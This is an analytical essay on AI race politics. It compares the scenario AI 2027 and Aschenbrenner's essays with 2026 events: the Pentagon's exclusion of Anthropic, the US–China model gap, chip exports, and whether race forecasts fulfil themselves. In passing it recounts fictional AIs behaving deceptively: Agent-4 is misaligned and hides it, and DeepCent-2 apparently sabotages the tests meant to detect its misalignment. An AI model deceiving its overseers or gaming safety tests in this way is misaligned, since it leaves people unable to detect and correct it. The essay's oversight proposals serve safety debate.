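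The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to the California decision because the armed forces can't plan properly if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Aschenbrenner similarly argues for a "sane chain of command" because he doesn't want chief executives deciding how the country uses its most powerful weapons. Anthropic answered, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, and could decline to buy the model if it didn't meet the Pentagon's needs. Both arguments can be right, because the Pentagon may need suppliers that don't impose special conditions and still have no good reason to stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

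Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

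This dispute makes the merger in *AI 2027* harder to believe, because the merger depends on five chief executives deciding not to sue. Anthropic sued over much less than the loss of its computing power, and industry trade associations (2026) filed a brief supporting it. But the executives in the story get seats in the merged project, and Hegseth offered Anthropic nothing comparable.

But the courts may be too slow to stop a takeover. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of interfering in military purchases during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court expedited the case but still took until nearly seven months after Hegseth's formal decision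 to rule on it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has superintelligence five months after the DPA order. If a rival's lawsuit took as long as Anthropic's and no judge suspended the order in the meantime, the rival might win two months after OpenBrain had superintelligence.

The Pentagon used its power against limits that Anthropic had placed on its AI, which should worry anyone who expects government control to bring more caution. But those limits were about military use. Hegseth didn't ask Anthropic to train models faster or ignore signs of misalignment, and officials who reject a supplier's rules about weapons could still want to switch off an AI that had lied to them. Exclusion also left Anthropic free to run its own research. It signed Trump's accord on superintelligence four days after losing in court, and in November it delayed its next model without needing permission.

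### Is a central project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner writes in *IV. The Project* that if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, "of course the Feds would step in". That is plausible, but stepping in could mean anything in the table above. Electricity, steel and computers all became essential to war, and the American government mostly bought them from private companies. It keeps a bomber's final designs secret without taking over the power stations and steelworks that supply the factory. The Pentagon could treat a general AI model the same way.

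The opposing case is that AI, like nuclear weapons, has a bottleneck. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres that only a few organisations can afford, so a government could control AI by controlling a small number of buildings, which it could never have done with electricity. Whoever steals the finished weights also gets most of the benefit, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing them without government help.

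Past projects support either view, depending on which ones superintelligence most resembles. The workshop's organisers sorted 35 American innovations into groups and checked whether the government had led each one. It had led 78% of megaprojects and 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 40% of general-purpose technologies and 23% of earlier advances in AI. Aschenbrenner will therefore probably convince more of the people who think of superintelligence as a giant construction project than of those who think of it as the next version of today's software.

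Some people in Washington want a central effort. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AGI Memo* (2025) called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, and a congressional commission on China had recommended something similar in 2024. But not everyone who supports competing with China wants such a project. In *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, Nusca (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had argued against one. All three were alarmed by the race to superintelligence.

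Security is the best argument for more government involvement, but it doesn't require a merger. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that American data centres rely on key components made in China, many of which an enemy could tamper with. It recommends fixing this whether or not the country launches a national project. Intelligence agencies could help several competing companies vet staff and inspect equipment, although protecting five sites would cost more than protecting one.

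Timing is another obstacle to a central project. The workshop's participants thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to organise one, partly because most people wouldn't notice a tenfold speed-up in research that caused no immediate, visible harm. Officials might recognise the speed-up only once the AI was building its successor, and a merger would then interrupt the work at the worst possible time. This is a good reason to think that if the government intervenes, it will start with the leading company, as it does in *AI 2027*.

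### Brake or accelerator?

A president could use the Defense Production Act to speed up AI development or to restrain it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* suggests invoking it to speed up production of data-centre components. The same authority over supplies might let a president limit how much computing power any project gets. In *AI 2027* the president does some of both, closing five projects and making the sixth much stronger. This ends the race between American companies, but OpenBrain doesn't slow down, because it is still racing China.

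So how much control the government has matters less than who can stop the work and what evidence they need. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and proposed seven safety features for a centralised project, without arguing for or against having one. Several of these features would have changed what happened to Agent-4.

The project would set danger thresholds in advance and halt if a model crossed them. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would need to make a positive case for safety before each stage of development. This would reverse the burden of proof in *AI 2027*, where worried researchers have to show that Agent-4 is dangerous, so inconclusive evidence would be a reason to stop.

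A board of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a new model or give an AI more freedom. Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding on the project's leaders. Unlike the executives on OpenBrain's committee, the board's members would have no product to sell. A president could still pressure them or try to replace them, and they would hear the same argument about China.

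Reporting would have to be quick. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever the project scales up its computing power by a set amount or a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. The trigger for dangerous abilities matters most in a fast takeoff, because at Agent-4's pace a quarterly report would cover about 13 years of algorithmic progress. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

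Staff who disagreed with their managers could use a protected channel, with someone else presenting their case to keep them anonymous. OpenBrain instead removes employees who might become whistleblowers. If the safety team's memo had gone to a board with the power to act on it, nobody would have needed to leak it to a newspaper. The public might then never have heard of Agent-4, which is a real drawback if the board made the wrong decision.

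Two of the features are groups that deal with the rival country. One would prepare responses to events such as the theft of a model's weights, and the other would develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement. With the first group, Aschenbrenner's project leaders would already have a plan when they learn of a Chinese theft while considering a three-month delay. With the second, the president in *AI 2027* would have had better answers when China offered concessions for a pause in November 2027.

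Hastings-Woodhouse agrees with Aschenbrenner that stopping autocratic states from dominating the world with AI should be a key priority. But under the proposal, the project's leaders should also stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they can't do it safely. This would be very hard for an organisation that Congress had funded to beat China. In *AI 2027*, many legislators say after the leak that stopping AI is their top priority, but Congress doesn't pass a law to stop it. Congress would therefore probably have to include the power to stop in the law that created the project.

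## Is China as close, and as committed to racing, as the scenarios assume?

Anyone with the legal power to stop an AI project would still face the usual argument that stopping would let China catch up. Measurements from 2026 mostly put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. That gap is wider than the two months in the critical scenes of *AI 2027*, though close to its forecast for 2026. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but Beijing's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy.

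### How much time does a two-month lead buy?

In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent has a progress multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain has one of 25. If DeepCent needs two months to reach OpenBrain's present level, the distance between them is

2 months × 10 = 20 ordinary months,

meaning the algorithmic progress that human researchers would make in 20 months without AI. Each month, this gap changes by OpenBrain's multiplier minus DeepCent's. If OpenBrain stops completely, the gap shrinks by 10 ordinary months every month and disappears in two. If OpenBrain only slows from 25 to 20, the gap keeps growing by 10 a month. OpenBrain could even slow to 10, giving up more than half its speed, without DeepCent getting any closer.

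So a full stop would sacrifice America's lead, but not every slowdown would. The think tank IFP makes a similar point about real policy, arguing that deliberately "paced" automated AI research might still improve AI much faster than today.

The table keeps DeepCent's multiplier at 10 and varies the lead. The last column assumes OpenBrain needs three months for safety work, roughly the time between the committee's vote and the first aligned model, Safer-2, in the slowdown ending.

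| OpenBrain's lead | Gap in ordinary months | If OpenBrain stops, the lead lasts | If it slows to 5, the lead lasts | Lowest multiplier that avoids falling behind for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 | 1 month | 2 months | About 7 |
| Two months | 20 | 2 months | 4 months | About 3 |
| Twelve months | 120 | 12 months | 24 months | 0 |

With a 12-month lead, OpenBrain could stop for three months and still be nine months ahead, so China would hardly be a reason to continue. A one-month lead wouldn't allow a stop that long, but OpenBrain could still slow from 25 to 7. A short lead leaves more room for caution than the committee's debate suggests.

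OpenBrain nevertheless loses its lead in the slowdown ending, for two reasons that this calculation leaves out. The first is that it returns to an older model. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, restarts Agent-3 and then builds the slower Safer-1. In *AI 2027*, the company spends October training a model less capable than the one it had in September. This reduces the gap immediately, even if research never slows. At a multiplier of 50, Agent-4's speed in September, a company makes 20 ordinary months of progress in about 12 days. Giving up a few weeks of Agent-4's work could therefore set OpenBrain back by more than the whole August gap, although it would keep some of what it had learned.

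The second reason is that DeepCent speeds up, so a slowdown that looks safe in August may not be safe by November. By February 2028 its multiplier is 150. If it had risen from 10 to only 40 while OpenBrain's stayed at 20, DeepCent would have closed a gap of 20 months of ordinary progress in one month.

The calculation makes other simplifications. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, whose supply AI doesn't speed up, so *AI 2027* estimates that a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. The calculation also leaves out diminishing returns and treats progress as a single quantity, although a company can be ahead in coding and behind in hacking.

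"Two months behind" could also mean that DeepCent has reached OpenBrain's June level. The story's numbers fit this reading well, because OpenBrain's multiplier in June was 10, the same as DeepCent's in August. OpenBrain's multiplier rose to 25 by August, so OpenBrain would have made about 35 ordinary months of progress over those two months. DeepCent would need three and a half months to make the same progress at its August speed, which would give OpenBrain noticeably more time.

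The most doubtful assumption is that DeepCent's speed does not depend on OpenBrain's. Real Chinese companies rely partly on American progress and would probably slow down somewhat if America did.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

*AI 2027* forecast that DeepCent, its fictional Chinese AI company, would be about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026. The forecast has held up well. Epoch AI calculates that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the federal testing body CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind.

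The gap seemed to narrow in the summer. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which soon ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence. The China specialist Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" in BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. This is a rough guide to China's position, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, and Anthropic's chief executive put it at 6–12 months.

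Several reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that it fell to 6% in June from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at about 3% in October.

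In December 2025, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, about 5% below the 152 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year. At that pace, the difference represents more than six months of progress.

Rankings can also hide weaknesses that matter in a military race. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 counted 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5, then the top-ranked American model. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that it performed "significantly below" the latest leading models at hacking.

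All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. The race in *AI 2027* is between models that companies keep for themselves, and the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. If Chinese companies hold back less, the gap between the best unreleased models is probably larger than these comparisons show.

A real lead of seven months is longer than OpenBrain's but represents less progress. If Chinese companies are moving at between the ordinary pace and the 1.7-fold pace that the *AI 2027* team estimated in November, a seven-month lead represents 7 to 12 months of progress at the ordinary pace, compared with OpenBrain's 20. America could therefore stop for about seven months before China caught up. If AI later sped up research tenfold in both countries and the gap was still only seven months of ordinary progress, China could close it in three weeks.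 America may well pull further ahead, but if it doesn't, a pause will become much riskier as AI takes over more of the research.

DeepCent cuts its lag from six months to two mainly by stealing Agent-2. The 2026 measurements support the scenario's starting point, but the dangerously small gap in August 2027 depends on a theft that better security might prevent.

### Chips, and what America has sold

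In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and slightly less a year later. China's real share is hard to measure, partly because some of its chips are smuggled and its companies rent chips abroad. According to a research firm's data in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026), more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. This would be about 4% of the 38 gigawatts that *AI 2027* expected the whole world to use for AI in 2026, or a third of the share it gave China. The Nexus Hubbard site in Texas alone would draw more than four times as much.

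America holds China back mainly by restricting its access to chips. McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of short essays from the Council on Foreign Relations, credit these export controls with helping to create the seven-month lead. In *AI 2027* the White House tightens the controls in August 2027 and again in December, but the real White House has already loosened them.

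In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip. The chips would pass through America so the US government could collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. McGuire estimated that the sales could add two to three years' growth to China's own AI computing power in 2026 alone. The official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

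This fits poorly with a government determined to win at any cost. In *AI 2027*, officials believe that small differences in AI could decide who dominates the world, and it is hard to imagine them selling DeepCent better chips for a 25% tariff. In the Council on Foreign Relations collection, Michael Horowitz considers the possibility that the sales were a cleverer way to compete, because Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia have less reason to support Chinese chipmakers. He would still bet that the chips help China compete. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued more simply that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to America.

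The sales had less effect than either side expected. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips still weren't selling. On 17 November, days after Huang stepped down, Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China. The US government hadn't withdrawn its permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

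Washington did tighten another rule that week, when Trump was due to visit China. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The new rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese customers need a licence to rent large numbers of them. AIAIAI.FYI reports that providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, and that cloud companies have already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of business. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes the administration as divided over how to control chip sales.

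Over the year, then, American policy moved towards the scenario, but not steadily. Officials care about China, but also about tariffs, Nvidia's profits and trade talks, and their priorities can change within months. A real scare might settle the argument in favour of the hawks. But officials were willing to sell China the H200, so it is fair to question them when they say that America must not lose two months to China.

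### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary commits to the race in mid-2026. He starts to nationalise AI research, and over the following year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent. More than 80% of new AI chips go to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

The real Chinese industry looked very different in 2026, with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai still releasing competing models. In January, Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. By mid-July its market value had grown from $7 billion to $65 billion, according to CAISI's assessment of its model GLM-5.2 (2026), although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Adam Segal, another contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations collection, calls private companies the main engines of China's AI economy, but he also recommends some humility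 about what outsiders think they know. The scenario allows a year for the merger, and a secret project could be hard to see, but Beijing doesn't seem to be combining the companies.

China's official AI plans are ambitious, but they are mostly not about racing to AGI. A 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is about spreading AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI. A government can meet these adoption targets with cheap, reliable models that are several months behind the best.

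Chinese leaders also talk about international rules more readily than Trump does. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump wanted to leave American regulation "exactly where it is", as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

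Some influential Chinese researchers take extreme risks seriously. In 2025 several of them set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and America. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its founding a pivotal moment for how China governs the most advanced AI, but expect obstacles at home and from rising tension abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that leading thinkers in China and the West have warned that the great powers must coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. These concerns make it more believable that Chinese researchers would frighten the General Secretary with evidence of misalignment, as they do in *AI 2027*.

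The strongest argument that China is racing starts with its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI would be only a step toward superintelligence. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), almost twice as many as any earlier open-weight model. Chinese buyers have also worked hard to get restricted chips.

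A White House memo accuses groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. An article from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memo as a sign of growing pressure in America for tighter controls. The accusation may also be true, in which case the campaigns show a strong desire to catch up.

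The Chinese government could also change its mind quickly. A plan from 2025 shows only what officials wanted then. If they came to believe that superintelligence was two years away and would decide who ruled the world, they have enough power over Chinese companies to order the merger of AI companies in *AI 2027* without persuading voters or winning a lawsuit.

The best argument that China is less committed to racing is that Beijing has repeatedly made choices that a government in such a race would avoid. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, an Nvidia chip that America had cleared for export, even though a shortage of chips was the companies' biggest problem. This makes sense if China wants its own chip industry in ten years, but very little sense if the race ends in 2027. Beijing also lets its companies publish the weights of their best models, which makes them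 available to American companies too. Publishing weights is a good way to win customers and influence abroad, but a government that saw these models as a decisive weapon would not allow it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything comes largely from American policymakers and think tanks.

The second case better describes the Chinese government up to now, but the first is a fair warning that this description could quickly go out of date. Which case is right matters much less for the American lead than for a deal with China. If Moonshot catches up, an American company that has paused loses its lead, whether Moonshot was seeking customers or following army orders. In a deal, though, a government that mainly wants factories to use AI would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence.

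### How Chinese readers met the story

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, much of the Chinese-language coverage in the first few days left out the US–China race. An article on Sina Finance and The Paper, two large mainstream sites, gave a timeline with no Chinese events. A video site carried part of a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, subtitled in Chinese, but the excerpt ended before they discussed China. Another writer kept the model theft and Taiwan in his summary and called *AI 2027* a science fiction article, which probably made the summary safer to publish.

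Chinese readers could still find the rest on the original website, which was accessible in China without special software. A blogger on Tencent News, summarising the entry in which China wakes up in mid-2026, joked that the country had woken up ahead of schedule. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had more than 155,000 views, and many people there objected that the story was biased against China.

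If Beijing saw AGI as a vital contest with America, it might have blocked the site or given the media an official line, so its apparent lack of interest fits a government that wasn't yet racing. But this is weak evidence, because few people read most of the articles and censors usually care more about posts that could bring crowds into the streets. *AI 2027* also includes the overthrow of the Chinese government, and a cautious editor might have cut China from the story for that reason alone. All this happened in 2025, before Kimi K3 and the arguments over the H200.

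### Who says no to a slowdown?

In both endings of *AI 2027*, China wants a mutual slowdown and America turns it down. The General Secretary's reasons are mostly selfish, since he is losing and fears for his government. Beijing's real calls for international rules may have a similar motive, because the country that is behind gains most when everyone slows down. But a selfish offer can still be worth accepting, and it may even be more reliable, since China would have a reason to keep the deal as long as it was behind.

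China isn't always the reasonable side in the story. In June 2028, American diplomats warn China that its model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run a set of tests designed by America's AI, but use their own older models to build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress. China's suspicion is understandable, because America has by then spent months trying to disrupt its AI research with cyberattacks.

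In the real talks of 2026, neither government has had to make a choice this hard. Xi has called for human control of AI, but that is not an offer to stop training a model or let American inspectors into a data centre. Trump has refused to slow down and hasn't found out whether China would. If the US offered a short pause with inspections on both sides, Beijing's response would be better evidence of its intentions than its speeches and plans are. If China refused, advocates of racing would have a much stronger argument.

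## Do these stories make a race more likely?

China and the United States will each act partly on what they expect the other to do. Some critics therefore argue that a widely read forecast of a race helps to cause one. This is plausible, and the criticism applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner's forecast than to *AI 2027*. But there is little evidence that either has changed a government decision, and American companies and officials were warning of an AI race with China years before either appeared.

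The podcast host Nathan Labenz accused both texts of making a race more likely in September 2026, after two weeks in China. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* list them as scenarios that "hyperstition the race". A hyperstition is an idea that comes true because people believe it.

### When a forecast can cause what it predicts

Not every race depends on what people believe about it. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race or hold back, and that each country values the possible results like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

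| A country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 3 |

If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 7p + 3(1 − p), or 4p + 3. Holding back is better when p is above 50%. If leaders lowered their estimate of p from 60% to 40% because of a forecast, they would switch from holding back to racing. The rival would then have a good reason to race as well, and the forecast would come true.

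Now suppose racing against a rival who holds back is worth 12 instead of 7. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so the forecast doesn't change the decision. Aschenbrenner's view is close to this because he thinks a country that cheated on a pause for three months might win everything. A leader who worries that the winner could lose control of its AI would value winning less and have more reason to ask what the rival will do.

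### The case against Aschenbrenner

The most developed version of the charge is a critique of *Situational Awareness* from the summer of 2024. It uses securitisation theory, which holds that people come to see something as a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that claim. People then allow measures they would normally refuse, such as lockdowns or detention without trial.

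A country's response to a danger depends on more than the danger's size. If pollution from a power station across the border killed ten of its people a year, hardly anyone would expect it to bomb the station, but if a missile killed five, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

The natural responses to a threat to the nation's survival are military strength, secrecy and getting ahead of the enemy, while the natural responses to a threat to humanity's survival are shared controls and mutual restraint. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears compared ten cases, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that efforts to protect humanity tended to fail when the great powers put national security first. The 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed partly for this reason,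 while the effort to save the ozone layer largely succeeded.

The critic then argues that Aschenbrenner chose the national version. *Situational Awareness* uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner also writes that he worries most that China or another adversary will steal an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion.

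This is why the critic rejects Aschenbrenner's claim to be describing what will happen. The Project would cost so much that a government would pay for it only if it believed the nation's survival was at stake. Aschenbrenner helps bring about The Project he predicts by trying to convince officials that survival is at stake. If nobody convinced them, governments might give up fairly little by agreeing not to build something they had never planned to pay for.

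The critic also doubts that America could build a lead and then use it for safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Officials who had spent years treating AI as a matter of national survival would find it hard to relax. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than America, when America was well ahead. If officials underestimated America's lead in AI in the same way, they might be unwilling to give up any of it, even if it were large.

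The word counts are weak evidence, because Aschenbrenner devotes a whole chapter to keeping superintelligence under control. Sears's cases are better evidence, but it is hard to tell whether talk of national security caused countries to compete. Nuclear weapons gave countries an enormous military advantage, unlike the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Perhaps governments talked about national security because the military stakes were high, and would have competed however anyone had described the bomb. If superintelligence would be as powerful a weapon as Aschenbrenner thinks, generals will probably recognize its military value even without forecasts like his.

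The argument about cost is also weaker now. Private companies are paying for most of the data centres without a government project, so AGI no longer depends on persuading Congress to spend trillions. But the critic is right that the essays give the alternatives little space. Aschenbrenner uses the race to argue against a pause, and he explained his reasons for distrusting a treaty more fully in his interview with Patel. Someone who read only the essays could easily conclude that nobody had a serious alternative.

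### What readers take from AI 2027

*AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. It says it is "emphatically" not doing this and expresses hope that what it depicts "does not come to pass".

Gyges, who objected to China's role in the plot, replies that intentions matter less than how people read the story. Gyges thinks most readers take it as a warning about competing with China, and only people who already care a great deal about AI safety see safety as the main point. Gyges suspects that Scott Alexander's rewriting made this worse, because the exciting parts are about the arms race. The main evidence is that Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027* and still answered a question about a pause by worrying about China. S.K., who defends the scenario against most of Gyges's objections, concedes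 that if people generally read it this way, Kokotajlo's mission has mostly failed.

Another reader in the same discussion argued the opposite. American policymakers had been competing with China for over a decade and usually responded to any new technology by saying that America must lead, so it was remarkable that the vice president didn't immediately dismiss a pause. This seems at least as reasonable as Gyges's interpretation, but neither reader can show what Vance would have said if he had never read *AI 2027*. Gyges is more convincing about the plot. Someone who remembers only the main conflict will remember two countries racing, even though the American decision to slow down saves humanity.

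### Who read them, and what changed?

Powerful people have read both texts. Trump's daughter Ivanka praised *Situational Awareness* on social media, and Fortune (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner was talking privately with technology executives, investors and policymakers, who treated him as "a kind of prophet". Kokotajlo told a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that his team talks to people in government and to partisans on both sides. He said reaching powerful groups was perhaps the team's third priority, after being correct and explaining its ideas clearly to a wide audience.

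None of this shows that these stories changed a government decision. For that to happen, an official would have to read one, change their mind because of it, and then act differently.

The most likely case is a recommendation made in November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

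The commission advises Congress and can't set up a project itself, but Congress sometimes acts on its ideas. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Commissioner Michael Kuiken said the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill about Chinese biotechnology companies, came from the commission.

Aschenbrenner may well have had some influence, given the timing and the phrase "Manhattan Project". *America's Superintelligence Project* credits him with bringing the idea to the mainstream, but says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his fellow commissioners himself. He had argued that China might surprise America at any time, and that America shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they thought. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner in the published interview.

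When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. He accepted that there were risks "along the way", but answered a question about misalignment by talking about China. The critics fear this way of thinking, whether or not Kuiken got it from an essay.

The commission also had little evidence that a race was already under way. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's full 793-page report offers no evidence for this claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in recommending that America race to build it. It also defines AGI inconsistently, as systems that are "as good as or better than" people but would also surpass the best human minds at every task.

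The race story is much older. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was only a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limiting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies.

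Several policies in the two texts also have earlier sources.

| Policy in the two texts | Earlier source | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A national AGI project | Discussions in Silicon Valley, for years before June 2024 | Congress had not created one |
| Closer work between the Pentagon and AI companies | The National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | The Pentagon signed contracts with AI companies, then excluded Anthropic |
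| Tighter controls on exports of chip technology | The same commission in 2021, then President Biden's controls of 2022 | Trump loosened some controls and tightened others |

Officials have also ignored Aschenbrenner's warning against building AI data centres in the Gulf, although the people around the president had every opportunity to read his essays. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that in November 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to two companies there, G42 and HUMAIN.

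Many of them didn't accept his premise. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning the AI race meant having the world run on American technology. These officials constantly discussed a race but didn't believe in the one that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo describe, so it is hard to blame the scenarios for their talk of a race.

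Companies have their own reasons to promote a race. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest, though he may believe everything he wrote. Transformer reports that his fund, which manages over $1.5 billion, invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, so it is likely to profit from the construction he recommends.

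For the prophecy to fulfil itself, China also has to respond. The best evidence that it might do so comes from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just declared, in the first line of its AI plan, that America was in a race for global dominance. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. So talk of a race can weaken the people in a rival country who favour restraint. But the participant was complaining about an official American plan, which Beijing has much more reason to take seriously than a story on a website. Labenz also reports that nobody he met in China described AI as a race, though he met only a small part of the country's AI community.

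### How the authors defend the method

*AI 2027* presents slowing down as better than racing, and its race ending kills almost everyone. A story like that could frighten leaders into cooperating. In October 1983, President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war that destroys a city in Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed, and that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. But his diary entry supports building weapons as well as avoiding war, so even a very frightening ending could lead a president to do either.

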